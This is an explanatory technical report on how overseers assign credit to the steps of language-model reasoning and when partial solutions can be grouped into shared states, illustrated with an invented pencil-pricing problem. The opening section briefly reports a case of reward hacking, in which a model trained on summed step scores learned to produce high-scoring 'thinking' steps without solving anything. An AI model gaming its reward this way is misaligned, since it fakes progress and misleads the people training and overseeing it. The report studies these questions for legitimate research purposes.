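# Choosing state abstractions for credit assignment in supervision of multi-step reasoning

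## What is a reasoning state, and why would an overseer group states together?

Large language models solve hard problems by writing out their reasoning before they answer. On a mathematics question, a model writes a chain of short steps, adding each one to the text so far, and ends with an answer that a program can often check. An overseer is the person, program or second model that judges this work. An overseer that looks at the steps as well as the answer faces the problem of credit assignment, which is to work out how much each step contributed to the final success or failure. The problem is older than language models. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) takes its wording of the problem from Minsky, who asked how to divide the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it.

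Long solutions make credit assignment hard. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a typical solution takes about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for grade-school problems and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. If a solution that long ends in a wrong answer, the grade alone doesn't show where it went wrong.

Outcome supervision gives feedback on the final answer only. Process supervision gives feedback on each step, usually through a process reward model, which is trained to score the steps of a solution. The training labels can come from people or from a model's own attempts to finish the problem. Lightman and colleagues paid people to judge whether each step was correct. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer, and measures it by having a model complete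 the solution several times from that step. This potential is not the same as correctness, though the two often coincide.

Scoring each step can be worth the effort. When Wang, Li and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of 256 solutions by a 70-billion-parameter model, their process reward model reached 44.5% on a set of 500 competition problems, against 40.4% for a model that scored whole solutions. Results in training are more mixed. Cheng and colleagues saw training collapse when they added up the step scores as rewards, because the model learned to produce high-scoring "thinking" steps without solving anything.

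### The step-by-step decision process

The standard way to make this precise is to treat reasoning as a sequence of decisions. In the formulation of Wang (2025), in *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning*, the reasoning state at step $t$ is the question together with all the reasoning steps written so far, $s_t = (Q, R_1, \dots, R_{t-1})$. The action is the next step, $R_t$. The new state is the old text with the new step at its end:

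$$s_{t+1} = s_t + R_t.$$

A reasoning state is therefore a partial solution, or prefix. Only the choice of the next step is random. The policy is the model itself, viewed as a rule that gives the probabilities of the next step for each reasoning state.

A rollout is one completion of a partial solution, sampled from the policy and then graded. The value $V(s)$ of a state is the probability that the policy reaches a correct final answer from that state. If 60 of 100 rollouts end correctly, the estimated value is 0.60. Value depends on both the text and the policy, so the same half-finished proof may have a value of 0.2 for a small model and 0.9 for a large one.

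The advantage of a step is the change in value that the step brings about, and it serves as the step's credit. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, write it as the value after the step minus the value before it:

$$A(s_t, R_t) = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

This short form holds because appending a step leads to exactly one new state and because no reward arrives before the end. It also means that when the credits of all the steps in a finished solution are added, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the final grade (1 or 0) minus the value of the bare question. For a correct solution to a question of value 0.70, the credits add up to 0.30. Most steps get almost no credit, since Kazemnejad and colleagues found, on a sample of competition problems, that the majority changed the chance of success little or not at all.

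### Four partial solutions to one problem

This report uses an invented example from here on. A shop buys 15 boxes of 24 pencils each. It sells three quarters of the pencils at 40 cents each and the rest at 25 cents each. How much money does it take in? (The answer is $130.50.) Suppose the policy solves this problem 70% of the time, and consider four ways it might begin. All the values are illustrative.

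| Partial solution | First step | Value | Credit of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "15 boxes of 24 pencils make 360 pencils." | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| B | "With 15 boxes holding 24 each, the shop has 360 pencils." | 0.78 | +0.08 |
| C | "Three quarters sell at 40 cents and one quarter at 25, so a pencil brings in 36.25 cents on average." | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| D | "15 boxes of 24 pencils make 350 pencils." | 0.60 | −0.10 |

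A and B are paraphrases. Their values differ slightly because the wording of a text somewhat affects what a model writes next. C is sound, but it leaves the policy with an awkward multiplication, 360 times 36.25, which it often gets wrong. D contains an error, but three quarters of 350 is 262.5 and the number of pencils must be whole, so the policy often goes back and corrects the total.

C and D thus receive the same negative credit, although C is a correct step and D is an error, because the advantage measures the change in the chance of success and both steps lower that chance by the same amount. Some process reward models use a stricter definition of error. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) models the moment at which a solution enters a "wrong state", from which it can no longer reach the correct answer. By that definition D is not yet in a wrong state, since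 the policy recovers from it six times in ten.

### What it costs to measure a value

The overseer does not know these values and has to estimate them. With language models there is a simple way to do so, which Kazemnejad and colleagues exploit: feed the partial solution back to the model, let it finish many times, and average the grades. (Zhang's survey adds a caution here. Re-reading a text does not restore the exact internal condition in which the model first wrote it, and that can add some noise of its own.)

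Each grade is a coin toss with success probability $p$, so the average of $n$ rollouts has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With $p = 0.5$ and 8 rollouts, this is about 0.18. Eight rollouts is realistic, since Wang, Li and colleagues used 8 for each step and Kazemnejad and colleagues used 9 by default.

Credit is harder to estimate precisely than value because it is a difference between two estimates and carries the noise of both. With 8 rollouts for each of two states whose values are near 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 0.25. Suppose the overseer wants to detect a difference of 0.05 with a standard error of half that size, 0.025. Solving $\sqrt{2 \times 0.25/n} = 0.025$ gives $n = 800$ rollouts for each state. Even the 256 rollouts per state that Kazemnejad and colleagues treat as "ground truth" leave a standard error of 0.044 on such a difference.

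In the pencil problem, A is better than C by 0.20, a large gap. Yet with 8 rollouts for each, C would tie with A or beat it in more than a quarter of comparisons. Errors also spread to neighbouring steps, because overestimating one state gives the step that leads into it too much credit and the next step too little, by the same amount.

For long solutions, the amount of computation becomes impractically large. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, averages about 23,000 tokens on the problems of one US high-school competition, according to Zhang's survey. If such a solution is divided into 20 equal steps, with 800 rollouts from each state, the model has to write close to 200 million tokens to judge it. Wang, Li and colleagues used only 8 rollouts per step to label about 440,000 solutions. They still list the amount of computation first among their method's limitations, although they found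 the method far cheaper than human labels.

Fewer rollouts are sometimes enough. Estimates are less noisy when a state's value is near 0 or 1, so at a value of 0.95, the same precision takes about 150 rollouts per state instead of 800. Training also tolerates more noise than judging individual steps does. The estimates of Kazemnejad and colleagues are unbiased for any number of rollouts, so errors on single steps tend to average out over many thousands of steps, and even one or three rollouts per state worked fairly well in their experiments. An overseer deciding whether a particular step was a mistake can't rely on this averaging.

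PPO, a standard training algorithm, instead uses a trained network to estimate the values. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that for most of training, this network did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, found that the network's estimates stayed close to the average success rate on the whole problem, so they barely differed between partial solutions. Research on better value networks continues, for instance in *TPPO* (2026). *InT* (2026) avoids value estimates by having the model compare its own steps with a reference solution and propose a replacement for the faulty one, but an overseer of new work will often lack a reference solution.

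### Why the same state hardly ever comes back

In many decision problems, such as moving a robot arm, different paths can lead to the same state, and every visit adds to what is known about that state. In text, however, each prefix identifies the one history that produced it, so the possible solutions form a tree whose branches never rejoin, as *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* (2026) explains. A and B express the same thought, and the policy will probably continue them in much the same way, but they are separate nodes, so a rollout from A adds nothing to the estimate for B.

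Agents that act in an environment fall between these cases. Different attempts at the same shopping or search task often reach the same results page, so *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) groups identical environment states across attempts, without extra rollouts.

Exact repetition also occurs in pure reasoning, mostly at the start of solutions. GRPO, a widely used training method, samples a group of solutions to one problem and compares each grade with the group's average. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that, under mild assumptions, this is equivalent to scoring every shared opening by the average grade of the solutions that begin with it. They also report that shared openings are very common in real training runs. But the sets of solutions that agree word for word can only shrink as the text gets longer. Once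 a solution differs from all the others, it is a singleton group, with no other solution to compare it with, and its estimated value is its own grade, 0 or 1.

Much of this variety is superficial. *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "3+4=7" and "4+3=7", which a search program will explore as two separate nodes. To measure how often this happens, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Exploration with Adaptive Gating for Efficient Problem Solving with Language Models*, sampled four next steps at a time on grade-school word problems and used a small language model to check which steps implied each other. On average, the four steps had 2.3 distinct meanings at the first level of the search and 1.8 at the fourth. This suggests that about half of the apparently different states were restatements, though the exact figures depend on how strict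 the small model was.

### What grouping does

A state abstraction, or grouping, is a rule that maps many reasoning states to one abstract state. The overseer pools the rollouts from all members of a group into one shared estimate. If A and B have 8 rollouts each, grouping them lowers the standard error from about 0.14 for each text to 0.10 for the pair. But the shared estimate has an expected value of 0.79, which is off by 0.01 for each text. Telling A and B apart with any confidence would have taken thousands of rollouts and taught the overseer nothing useful.

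The term has a stricter meaning in work on agents, where the abstract state replaces the text that the model reads. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026), for example, requires a compact summary of the history that lets a fixed agent perform as well as it did with the full history. Grouping states for credit assignment changes only the overseer's records, not the policy, and the model still reads its full text.

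In the finest grouping, every text is its own group, and the estimates are right on average but very noisy. In the coarsest, all partial solutions to a problem share one value, as GRPO's group average in effect assumes. The estimate is then stable, but every step gets zero credit until the final grade arrives. The strictest standard for merging without loss is called bisimulation. Between the finest and coarsest groupings, the result depends on which features of the text the rule compares. Wang, Song and colleagues noticed that SimCSE, a general-purpose measure of sentence similarity, is often insensitive to numbers. A grouping based on it could easily merge A with D, which differ by a single digit.

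Chen and colleagues tried the opposite rule and considered only numbers. In their method, Numca, the abstract state is the set of numbers that have appeared so far, and all sampled solutions that pass through the same set share a value. This would group A with B and keep C and D apart. On about 5,000 partial solutions to mathematics problems, Numca's estimates differed from reference values by 0.136 on average, against 0.164 for the plain group average. Each reference value came from only 20 rollouts, so part of both errors is noise in the reference values. On science questions, where numbers are rarer, Numca had no advantage (0.217 against 0.215).

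Numca also groups in a second sense, by joining all the tokens between one new number and the next into a single longer action and giving them all the same credit. Kazemnejad and colleagues similarly compute one advantage for a whole reasoning step and assign it to every token in that step. Joining adjacent pieces of one solution reduces the number of values to estimate, but each estimate still uses the rollouts of a single text. Merging A with B keeps all the solution's steps and gives each estimate more rollouts. An overseer can do either without the other, and they can cause different errors. A step that is too long can contain both a mistake and its repair and get a credit near zero, while a group of texts that is too broad can give a good step the value of a bad one.

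## When can two partial solutions be treated as the same without error?

In the pencil problem, pooling the rollouts of A and B put each estimate off by 0.01. For some groupings this error is exactly zero, under conditions that mathematicians worked out long before language models existed. Two of these conditions are lumpability, which applies to a process that runs by itself, and bisimulation, which applies to a process in which someone chooses actions. Most work on state abstraction starts from bisimulation, but when only the final answer is graded, bisimulation merges far too many partial solutions. An overseer who wants correct credit needs something closer to lumpability.

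### Two classical conditions

A Markov chain is a process that moves from state to state with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Kemeny and Snell, in their textbook on finite Markov chains, asked when one can replace the states by groups of states and still have a Markov chain. Their answer is lumpability. For any two groups $C$ and $D$, every state in $C$ must have the same total probability of moving into $D$:

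$$\sum_{u \in D} P(u \mid s) = \sum_{u \in D} P(u \mid s') \quad \text{for all } s, s' \in C.$$

Two states in $C$ may move to different states in $D$, as long as their total probabilities of moving into $D$ are equal. Knowing only the groups then lets us predict the next group as well as knowing the states would.

A decision process adds actions and rewards. Givan, Dean and Greig extended the idea to this case, and Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, restate their definition. A grouping is a bisimulation if any two states $s$ and $s'$ in the same group satisfy, for every action $a$,

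$$r(s,a) = r(s',a) \quad \text{and} \quad P(C \mid s,a) = P(C \mid s',a) \ \text{ for every group } C.$$

Suppose the states are divided into groups so that, for any two states in the same group, each action earns the same immediate reward and has the same probability of leading to each group. Two states are bisimilar if some grouping of this kind puts them together.

Repeated splitting finds the coarsest such grouping. The procedure starts with all states in one group and separates those whose rewards differ for some action. It then splits any group in which two states have different probabilities of reaching some group under the same action, and repeats this until no group splits. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, gave an algorithm that finds the coarsest valid refinement of any starting partition. According to Ferns and colleagues, the computation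 grows with the number of actions times the cube of the number of states. This is manageable for a small maze but infeasible for text.

The definition covers rewards, actions and transitions, and no policy appears in it. For reasoning text, this omission has large consequences.

### From the same model to the same best action

Bisimulation is strict, and an agent that only needs to act well can often merge more states. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, sorted the known kinds of grouping into five types, ordered from finest to coarsest. Most of them use the action value $Q(s,a)$, the expected total reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following some policy from then on. The optimal action value assumes that this policy is the best possible one. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, a short later paper by the same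 three researchers, summarises the five types and their guarantees.

| States in a group share | What the grouping preserves | Is the best policy for the groups also best in the full process? |
|---|---|---|
| the same model | rewards and transitions between groups, for every action (bisimulation is the standard example) | Yes |
| the same action values under any policy | the value of each action, whatever the agent does afterwards | Yes |
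| the same optimal action values | the value of each action, if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Yes |
| the same best action and value | the best action and what it is worth | Yes |
| the same best action | the best action only | Not always |

Grouping states by best action alone fails because it can merge states with different values. Suppose two states have the same best action, but one is worth 5 and the other 1. If they are merged with equal weight, each appears to be worth 3. An agent choosing earlier between the state worth 5 and a sure reward of 4 will then take the 4. Grouping by both best action and value avoids this mistake, though Walsh and colleagues note that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns action values from experience, may not converge with such groups unless the agent collects its experience with a fixed policy.

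They also built a small example to show how much each kind of grouping reduces the number of states. In their grid world, a state consists of a position (X and Y), a colour and a counter, and the colour and the counter can each take $d$ values. Keeping the optimal action values requires X, Y and the colour. Keeping the best action and its value requires only X and Y, so the number of groups no longer grows with $d$. Keeping the best action alone requires only X, but an agent that plans with X alone gets a worse policy.

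Terminology for the "same model" grouping varies. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction*, equate it with bisimulation, whereas *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* separates the two and finds that bisimulation can be coarser. An overseer of reasoning faces the same difficulty under either definition.

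### Why a final-answer grader makes unfinished solutions interchangeable

Suppose a grader checks only the final answer, and solutions have a length limit. Suppose also that two partial solutions $s$ and $s'$ to the same problem have the same length left, and that we append the same step $a$ to both.

If $a$ does not finish the solution, both rewards are 0. The new texts $s+a$ and $s'+a$ are again unfinished, concern the same problem and have the same length left, so they belong in the same group. If $a$ states the final answer, the grader checks only that answer, so both texts get the same grade and both are finished. These two cases cover every possible action, so grouping unfinished texts by problem and length left satisfies the definition of a bisimulation. The splitting procedure therefore never separates texts within such a group.

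Every text in the group has an optimal value of 1, because the step "The answer is $130.50" earns full marks whatever the model has written so far, provided there is room left to write it. If A, B, C and D have the same length left, they are all bisimilar, although D contains an error. An opening that lists the capitals of Europe and has the same length left is bisimilar to them too. An unfinished solution to any other exercise with the answer $130.50 also meets the same two conditions. An overseer who computed credit from optimal values would give every step 0, except a wrong final answer, which would get −1.

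Coarser groupings cannot fix this, because they merge at least as much. Grouping by optimal action values, for example, does not separate texts by length until they are near the length limit.

Whether different prefixes collapse into one state depends on what the grader checks. A proof checker such as Lean checks the whole proof, so one false line near the top can invalidate every continuation, and a prefix with that line is not bisimilar to one without it. Bisimulation also separates states for agents in an environment, such as the pages of a shop's website, where the action "click Buy" has different effects on different pages. The collapse is specific to free text under a final-answer grader, which is the most common setting for training models on mathematics.

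The theory holds for its intended purpose of helping an agent find the best policy, because the earlier text makes no difference to a solver that already knows what to write. But credit, as the previous section defined it, concerns the value of a given, imperfect policy, which is a separate problem. *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) notes that researchers have studied abstraction extensively for learning policies but hardly at all for evaluating a given policy from data collected under another policy. It therefore introduces separate conditions for evaluation.

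### Bisimilar states can have different values

Two bisimilar states can have different values under a fixed policy. Suppose that in both $s_1$ and $s_2$, the action "right" earns 1 and ends the process, while "wrong" earns 0 and ends it. The rewards and transitions are identical, so the states are bisimilar. But if a policy chooses "right" with probability 0.8 in $s_1$ and 0.6 in $s_2$, the states have values 0.8 and 0.6. The difference reaches its maximum of 1 when the policy always chooses "right" in one state and always chooses "wrong" in the other.

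Action values can also differ. If a state $t_1$ leads to $s_1$ and a state $t_2$ leads to $s_2$, each through its only action, "go", then $t_1$ and $t_2$ are also bisimilar, but "go" has value 0.8 in $t_1$ and 0.6 in $t_2$.

Merging bisimilar states therefore does not preserve the value of every policy, although the literature sometimes says it does. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in an appendix to *BIPACE*, a method for training agents, write that merging bisimilar states preserves both state values and action values "for every policy". Walsh and colleagues similarly describe the "same action values" grouping as one that preserves them "for all policies", and rank it as coarser than bisimulation. If "all policies" includes policies that treat merged states differently, that ranking is wrong, since $t_1$ and $t_2$ have the same model but not the same action values. Requiring the same action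 values under all such policies would also merge almost nothing in text, because for nearly any two unfinished solutions, some policy recovers from one and fails from the other.

Both statements become true if the policy chooses each action with the same probability in all states that are merged together. The proof is by induction on the number of steps remaining. Suppose the values are equal within every group when $k$ steps remain. With $k+1$ steps remaining, each action has the same reward and the same probability of reaching each group from any two bisimilar states, and the policy chooses it with the same probability in both, so their values are also equal.

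In much of the literature this restriction holds automatically, because the agent sees only the abstract state and so can't act differently in two states that share one. An overseer's grouping doesn't constrain the language model this way, so the model continues A differently from D even when the overseer groups them together. The slip does little harm in BIPACE itself, because its error analysis uses a distance between states that depends on the current policy.

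### Bisimulation for one policy

The remedy is to build the policy into the condition. Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, introduced a version of bisimulation distance tied to a given behaviour policy. The corresponding yes-or-no condition, on-policy bisimulation, averages over the actions in the proportions in which the policy $\pi$ chooses them:

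$$r^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, r(s,a), \qquad P^\pi(C \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(C \mid s,a).$$

Two states may share a group if they have the same $r^\pi$ and, for every group $C$, the same $P^\pi(C \mid \cdot)$. Fixing the policy turns the decision process into a Markov chain in which the model keeps writing, and the requirement on $P^\pi$ is the lumpability condition for that chain. Merged states then have equal values, by the same backward argument as before. Steps that share a starting group and an ending group also have equal credit, so the overseer can pool rollouts freely.

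The condition also suits text because the continuations need not match word for word. After A, the model might write "Three quarters of 360 is 270", and after B, "So 270 pencils go at 40 cents". If these lead to the same group with the same probability, A and B can still be equivalent.

On-policy bisimulation requires more than equal values. C and D both have a value of 0.60, but their values may change differently at the next step. From C, the next step is the multiplication, after which the solution is nearly certain to succeed or nearly certain to fail. From D, the model may first compute three quarters of 350 and notice the problem only later, so its chance of success is still about 0.60 after the next step. In that case C and D are not equivalent, although merging them would not harm estimates of the present policy's values. But the overseer can't group partial solutions by values it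 hasn't estimated yet.

A grouping that depends on the policy also goes out of date when the policy changes. Suppose that training teaches the model long multiplication. The value of C rises from 0.60 to 0.92 and the value of the bare question rises from 0.70 to 0.85, while D stays at 0.60. The credit for the first step of C changes from −0.10 to +0.07. An overseer who still pooled C with D in equal parts would estimate 0.76 for both and still give the step a credit of −0.09. Classical bisimulation depends only on the problem and the grader, so it would never need such an update, but it also can't distinguish C from D at any stage of training.

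Taken literally, though, the on-policy condition has the opposite problem, because hardly any two unfinished texts meet it. Even the paraphrases A and B, at 0.80 and 0.78, fail. Ferns and colleagues raise the same objection to the classical definition, which requires probabilities to agree exactly. In practice the probabilities are usually estimates, and a small change in one can separate states that belong together. For a mathematics problem with a final-answer grader, an exact grouping thus merges either nearly everything or nearly nothing, and a useful grouping has to accept some error.

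### Training on the exact state in puzzles

Tasks in which different histories lead to exactly the same state show how much merging can achieve when it introduces no error. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) uses three such puzzles: Sudoku, Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) and Futoshiki (filling a grid under greater-than signs). The current board contains everything that matters for the rest of the game, regardless of the order of the moves that produced it. Earlier moves still have lasting effects, because success depends on the board. For example, a box pushed into a corner in Sokoban can never be moved out. Bisimulation therefore does not merge all unfinished games.

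They trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in three versions that differed only in what the model reads before each move. One version reads the starting board and the moves so far, another reads only the current board, and the third reads the current board and all earlier boards and moves. Each version had a short supervised warm-up, then GRPO training with a reward of 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 otherwise. At test time, a separate model predicted each new board from the old board and the move, so the solver did not need the real game. The table gives the average percentage of successful attempts, with 128 attempts at each test puzzle.

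| Model and input | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, starting board and moves | 93.5 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, current board only | 97.1 | 76.1 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, all boards and moves | 91.1 | 57.4 | 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, starting board and moves | 0.0 | 1.0 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, current board only | 86.0 | 89.7 | 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, all boards and moves | 83.0 | 43.6 | 67.4 |

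The version that reads only the current board scores highest in every column. Part of its lead over the moves-only version comes from not having to work out the board from a list of moves. The comparison with the version that reads everything is more relevant to grouping, because both see the current board but only the board-only version treats all histories with that board as the same. Dropping the history added between 3 points (Qwen2.5-3B on Sudoku) and 46 points (the same model on Sokoban), though some of that gain may be due to the shorter input.

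The current-board version again beat the moves-only version on every task when the puzzles were harder than those in training. With Qwen3-4B, it succeeded in 32% of attempts at these Sokoban puzzles and 43% of attempts at these Futoshiki puzzles, while the moves-only version solved none.

When Yuan and Xie trained the models only by supervised learning on fixed solutions, dropping the history no longer helped consistently. Without the history, Qwen2.5-3B did much better on Sokoban (52.5 against 35.7) but worse on Sudoku (51.3 against 62.0) and Futoshiki (36.6 against 50.3). Merging seems to help most reliably when the model learns from its own attempts under a sparse reward, where histories rarely repeat and each attempt carries little information.

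GRPO gives every move in an attempt the same credit. In another experiment, Yuan and Xie instead used each move's exact optimal advantage, which a program can compute for these puzzles. Given only the list of moves, Qwen3-4B then reached 54.8% on Futoshiki, up from 0.1%, which suggests that poor credit assignment had caused much of the earlier failure. The evidence is not conclusive, because these runs also skipped the supervised warm-up, and the smaller model fell from 61.3% to 44.1% on the same puzzle. Even when both versions received exact credit, the one given the current board scored 7 to 94 points higher. A model that reads histories still has to learn, case by case, that different histories leading to the same board call for the same move.

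To test whether models trained on the full input had learned to ignore the history, Yuan and Xie removed parts of the input after training. Without the current board, Qwen3-4B solved almost nothing. With only the current board, its score fell from 89.1% to 39.2% on Sudoku, from 44.2% to 26.6% on Futoshiki and from 58.2% to 3.1% on Sokoban. Yuan and Xie conclude that the model relies mainly on the current board, but the Sokoban result fits this conclusion badly. Part of the drop may have occurred because input without any history was new to the model, but the model may also play the same board differently depending on how it got there. In that case, the board would be an exact state of the game, but grouping partial solutions by board could still give wrong estimates of this model's values.

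### What the theory and the puzzles leave out

The theoretical part of Yuan and Xie's paper gives upper bounds on how far the best policy found in training falls short of the optimal one. The main term, for both kinds of input, is

$$H \sqrt{\max \, \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{d^{*}}{d}\right)^{2}\right]} \; \varepsilon_{\text{stat}}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps and $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ bounds the typical error of the estimated advantages. The ratio $d^{*}/d$ compares how often the optimal policy and the current policy reach the same point and take the same action there. If each point is a full history, the ratio can grow exponentially with $H$, because the current policy may extremely rarely produce the histories that the optimal policy follows. The ratio can stay moderate when each point is a board, since all histories that lead to the same board count together.

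In a toy task, a lock has ten positions in a row, and at each position one of two actions moves the agent forward while the other sends it back to the start. A small network given the current position learned the combination within 30,000 training steps, but one given the list of past actions had not reached the goal after 800,000.

The bound for the compact state has an additional term, $2H^3\varepsilon_{\mathcal{P}}$, where $\varepsilon_{\mathcal{P}}$ is the probability that the predicted next state is wrong. With 20 steps and at most 1 point of reward per step, this term alone exceeds the largest possible total reward unless the predictor is wrong less than once in 800 steps. Both results are upper bounds, so comparing them doesn't prove that learning from full histories must be slow. The compact-state result also assumes that the policy reads only the compact state and so acts the same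 way on merged histories. A language model that reads its whole text does not satisfy this assumption.

The experiments also leave out the kind of reasoning an overseer would want to judge, because Yuan and Xie had the models output each move without any written reasoning. When they allowed it, the model worked out future boards in its text and tried to solve the whole puzzle at once. For mathematics, they propose a state made up of the lemmas and intermediate results established so far, but they did not test it. Under that rule, A and B would share a state. D would differ from them if its 350 were recorded, which depends on which results someone decides to count as established. Yuan and Xie also warn that a summary is a valid state only if it keeps everything that affects the future, which ordinary summarisation does not guarantee.

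### How many histories have the same future?

Histories can also be grouped by the model's behaviour instead of the rules of a game. *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (Hu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) counts two histories as one state if the model's probabilities for the entire remaining text are the same up to a small tolerance. This is related to trace equivalence, under which two states are equivalent if the same actions produce the same distribution of observations. *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, Panangaden and Precup, 2009) compares trace equivalence with bisimulation.

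This equivalence guarantees equal values when the two partial solutions address the same problem, the grader checks only the final answer, and the tolerance is zero, because the remaining text contains the answer. It is stricter than on-policy bisimulation because the continuations must also agree in their wording. Hu and colleagues also merge partial solutions to different problems, where the guarantee fails because the same continuation may be correct for one problem and wrong for the other.

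Hu and colleagues measured the merging of histories into states on a sliding puzzle of two rows and three columns, which has 120 legal positions. A history is a starting position plus the moves so far. They trained a transformer with about 14,000 parameters using GRPO, starting from random weights. The puzzle is small enough that they could expand everything the model might do after each history and compare these futures directly. They counted only histories that the model was reasonably likely to produce, and defined the compression ratio as 1 minus the ratio of distinct states to histories.

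This ratio followed a V shape during training, and a grouping computed at any one stage would have been wrong at the next. The ratio began near 100%, since an untrained model chooses moves almost at random everywhere and all histories have nearly the same future. It fell steeply as the model learned to prefer different moves in different positions. Later it rose again and levelled off between 65% and 91%, so that 100 histories corresponded to between 9 and 35 states, because paths from many starting positions had begun to pass through a few shared states on the way to the solution.

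At the beginning of the V, where the model plays at random, the equivalence merges a position one move from the goal with a distant one, because the model's future moves have the same distribution in both. Random play is much more likely to solve the nearer position, since success in this puzzle depends on the starting position and all the moves together. Positions with the same future behaviour can therefore differ in value, so an overseer assigning credit would have to compare the likely grades as well as the likely continuations.

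Nobody can enumerate the states of large models, so it is unknown whether they compress their histories to a similar degree. Hu and colleagues argue that some merging is unavoidable, because a model with $d$ parameters can represent at most on the order of $e^d$ distinguishable futures, while the number of histories grows exponentially with length. But this bound does not require any merging at realistic lengths. For a billion parameters, $e^d$ is about 10 to the power of 434 million, while a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives only $10^{50{,}000}$ texts of 10,000 tokens. The bound therefore allows a model of that size to represent a different future for each text.

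## How much error does merging nearly equivalent states add?

Since exact groupings are of little use for text, an overseer has to merge texts whose values differ a little. The resulting error depends on how far the true values in a group differ (the within-group spread) and on how the overseer computes the shared estimate. If every rollout runs to a final answer, the error never exceeds the spread. If the overseer bootstraps, estimating a group's value from the estimated values of the groups that follow it, even a small spread can add a new error at every remaining step.

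### Full rollouts keep the error inside the group

Let $e$ be the difference between the highest and the lowest true value in a group. The overseer runs rollouts from several members and averages all the grades. Apart from sampling noise, the result is a weighted mean of the true values,

$$\bar V = \sum_i w_i V(s_i),$$

where $w_i$ is the share of the rollouts that started from text $s_i$. A weighted mean lies between the lowest and the highest value, and so does each $V(s_i)$. Two numbers in an interval of width $e$ are at most $e$ apart, so

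$$|\bar V - V(s_i)| \le e \quad \text{for every member } s_i.$$

The length of the solution does not appear in this bound because the policy continues each actual text, and the grader marks the answer that text led to.

Merging adds the most error to the value estimates of a group's rare members. Suppose a group holds nine paraphrases of A from the pencil problem, each with a value of 0.80, and one copy of D, with a value of 0.60. With equal numbers of rollouts from each, the shared estimate is 0.78, which is 0.02 too low for the paraphrases and 0.18 too high for D. The false step "15 boxes of 24 pencils make 350 pencils" then gets a credit of +0.08 instead of −0.10, so the grouping rewards the step that the overseer most needs to catch, even though the average error in the group is small.

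Credit is the difference between two values, so if both come from groups with spread $e$, the credit can be off by as much as $2e$. The estimated credit is certain to have the right sign only when the true credit is larger than $2e$ in size. If the texts before and after a step are in the same group, the step gets no credit, though its true credit is then at most $e$ in size. Most steps change the chance of success very little, so even a spread of 0.05 can give many of them the wrong sign. When the credits are summed over a whole solution, the intermediate values cancel and so do their errors, so merging moves credit between steps without changing the total.

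### Bootstrapping lets small errors add up

Full rollouts are expensive. A cheaper method samples only the next step, looks up the estimate for the group it leads to, and uses that estimate in place of a grade. Any method that plans in a simplified process made of groups does the same thing. For a group $G$, the estimate then satisfies

$$\tilde V(G) = \sum_{s \in G} w(s)\, \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma\, \tilde V(G') \mid s \,\right],$$

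where $G'$ is the next group and $r$ is any reward earned on the way. The discount $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay.

Let $\delta$ be the largest error of any group's estimate for any of its members. Replacing the estimates on the right-hand side by true values changes the result by at most $\gamma\delta$. What remains is the weighted mean of the members' true values, which is off by at most $e$ for each member. Together these give $\delta \le e + \gamma\delta$, or

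$$\delta \le \frac{e}{1-\gamma}.$$

At a discount of 0.99, the error can reach 100 times the spread. Without discounting, this formula gives no finite bound, but we can still bound the error by counting steps if solutions have limited length. If all texts in a group have the same number of steps left, each step backwards from the end adds at most $e$, so the error with $k$ steps left is at most $ke$.

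The following chain of groups comes close to this worst case. Most texts in group 1 have a value of 0.30. They lead to texts in group 2 that have the same value, but nearly all the other texts in group 2 have a value of 0.32. Those other texts lead to texts in group 3 with a value of 0.32, where nearly all the others have a value of 0.34, and so on. Values within a group differ by at most 0.02, yet with 20 such transitions, the bootstrapped estimate for group 1 is close to 0.70. Full rollouts from group 1 would give an estimate of about 0.30.

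The chain depends on lopsided weights, and the choice of weights can limit the loss. In a 2006 paper on approximate value iteration with aggregated states, Van Roy weighted a group's members by how often the resulting policy visits them. This removes one of the two factors of $1/(1-\gamma)$ from the bound on the policy's loss, when that loss is averaged over the states the policy visits.

Suppose again that groups never mix texts from different steps, and that each text is weighted by how often the policy reaches it from the question. The simplified process then enters each group exactly as often as the real one does. The bootstrapped value of the bare question is therefore exact, and at every later step the errors average to zero over all the texts under the same weights.

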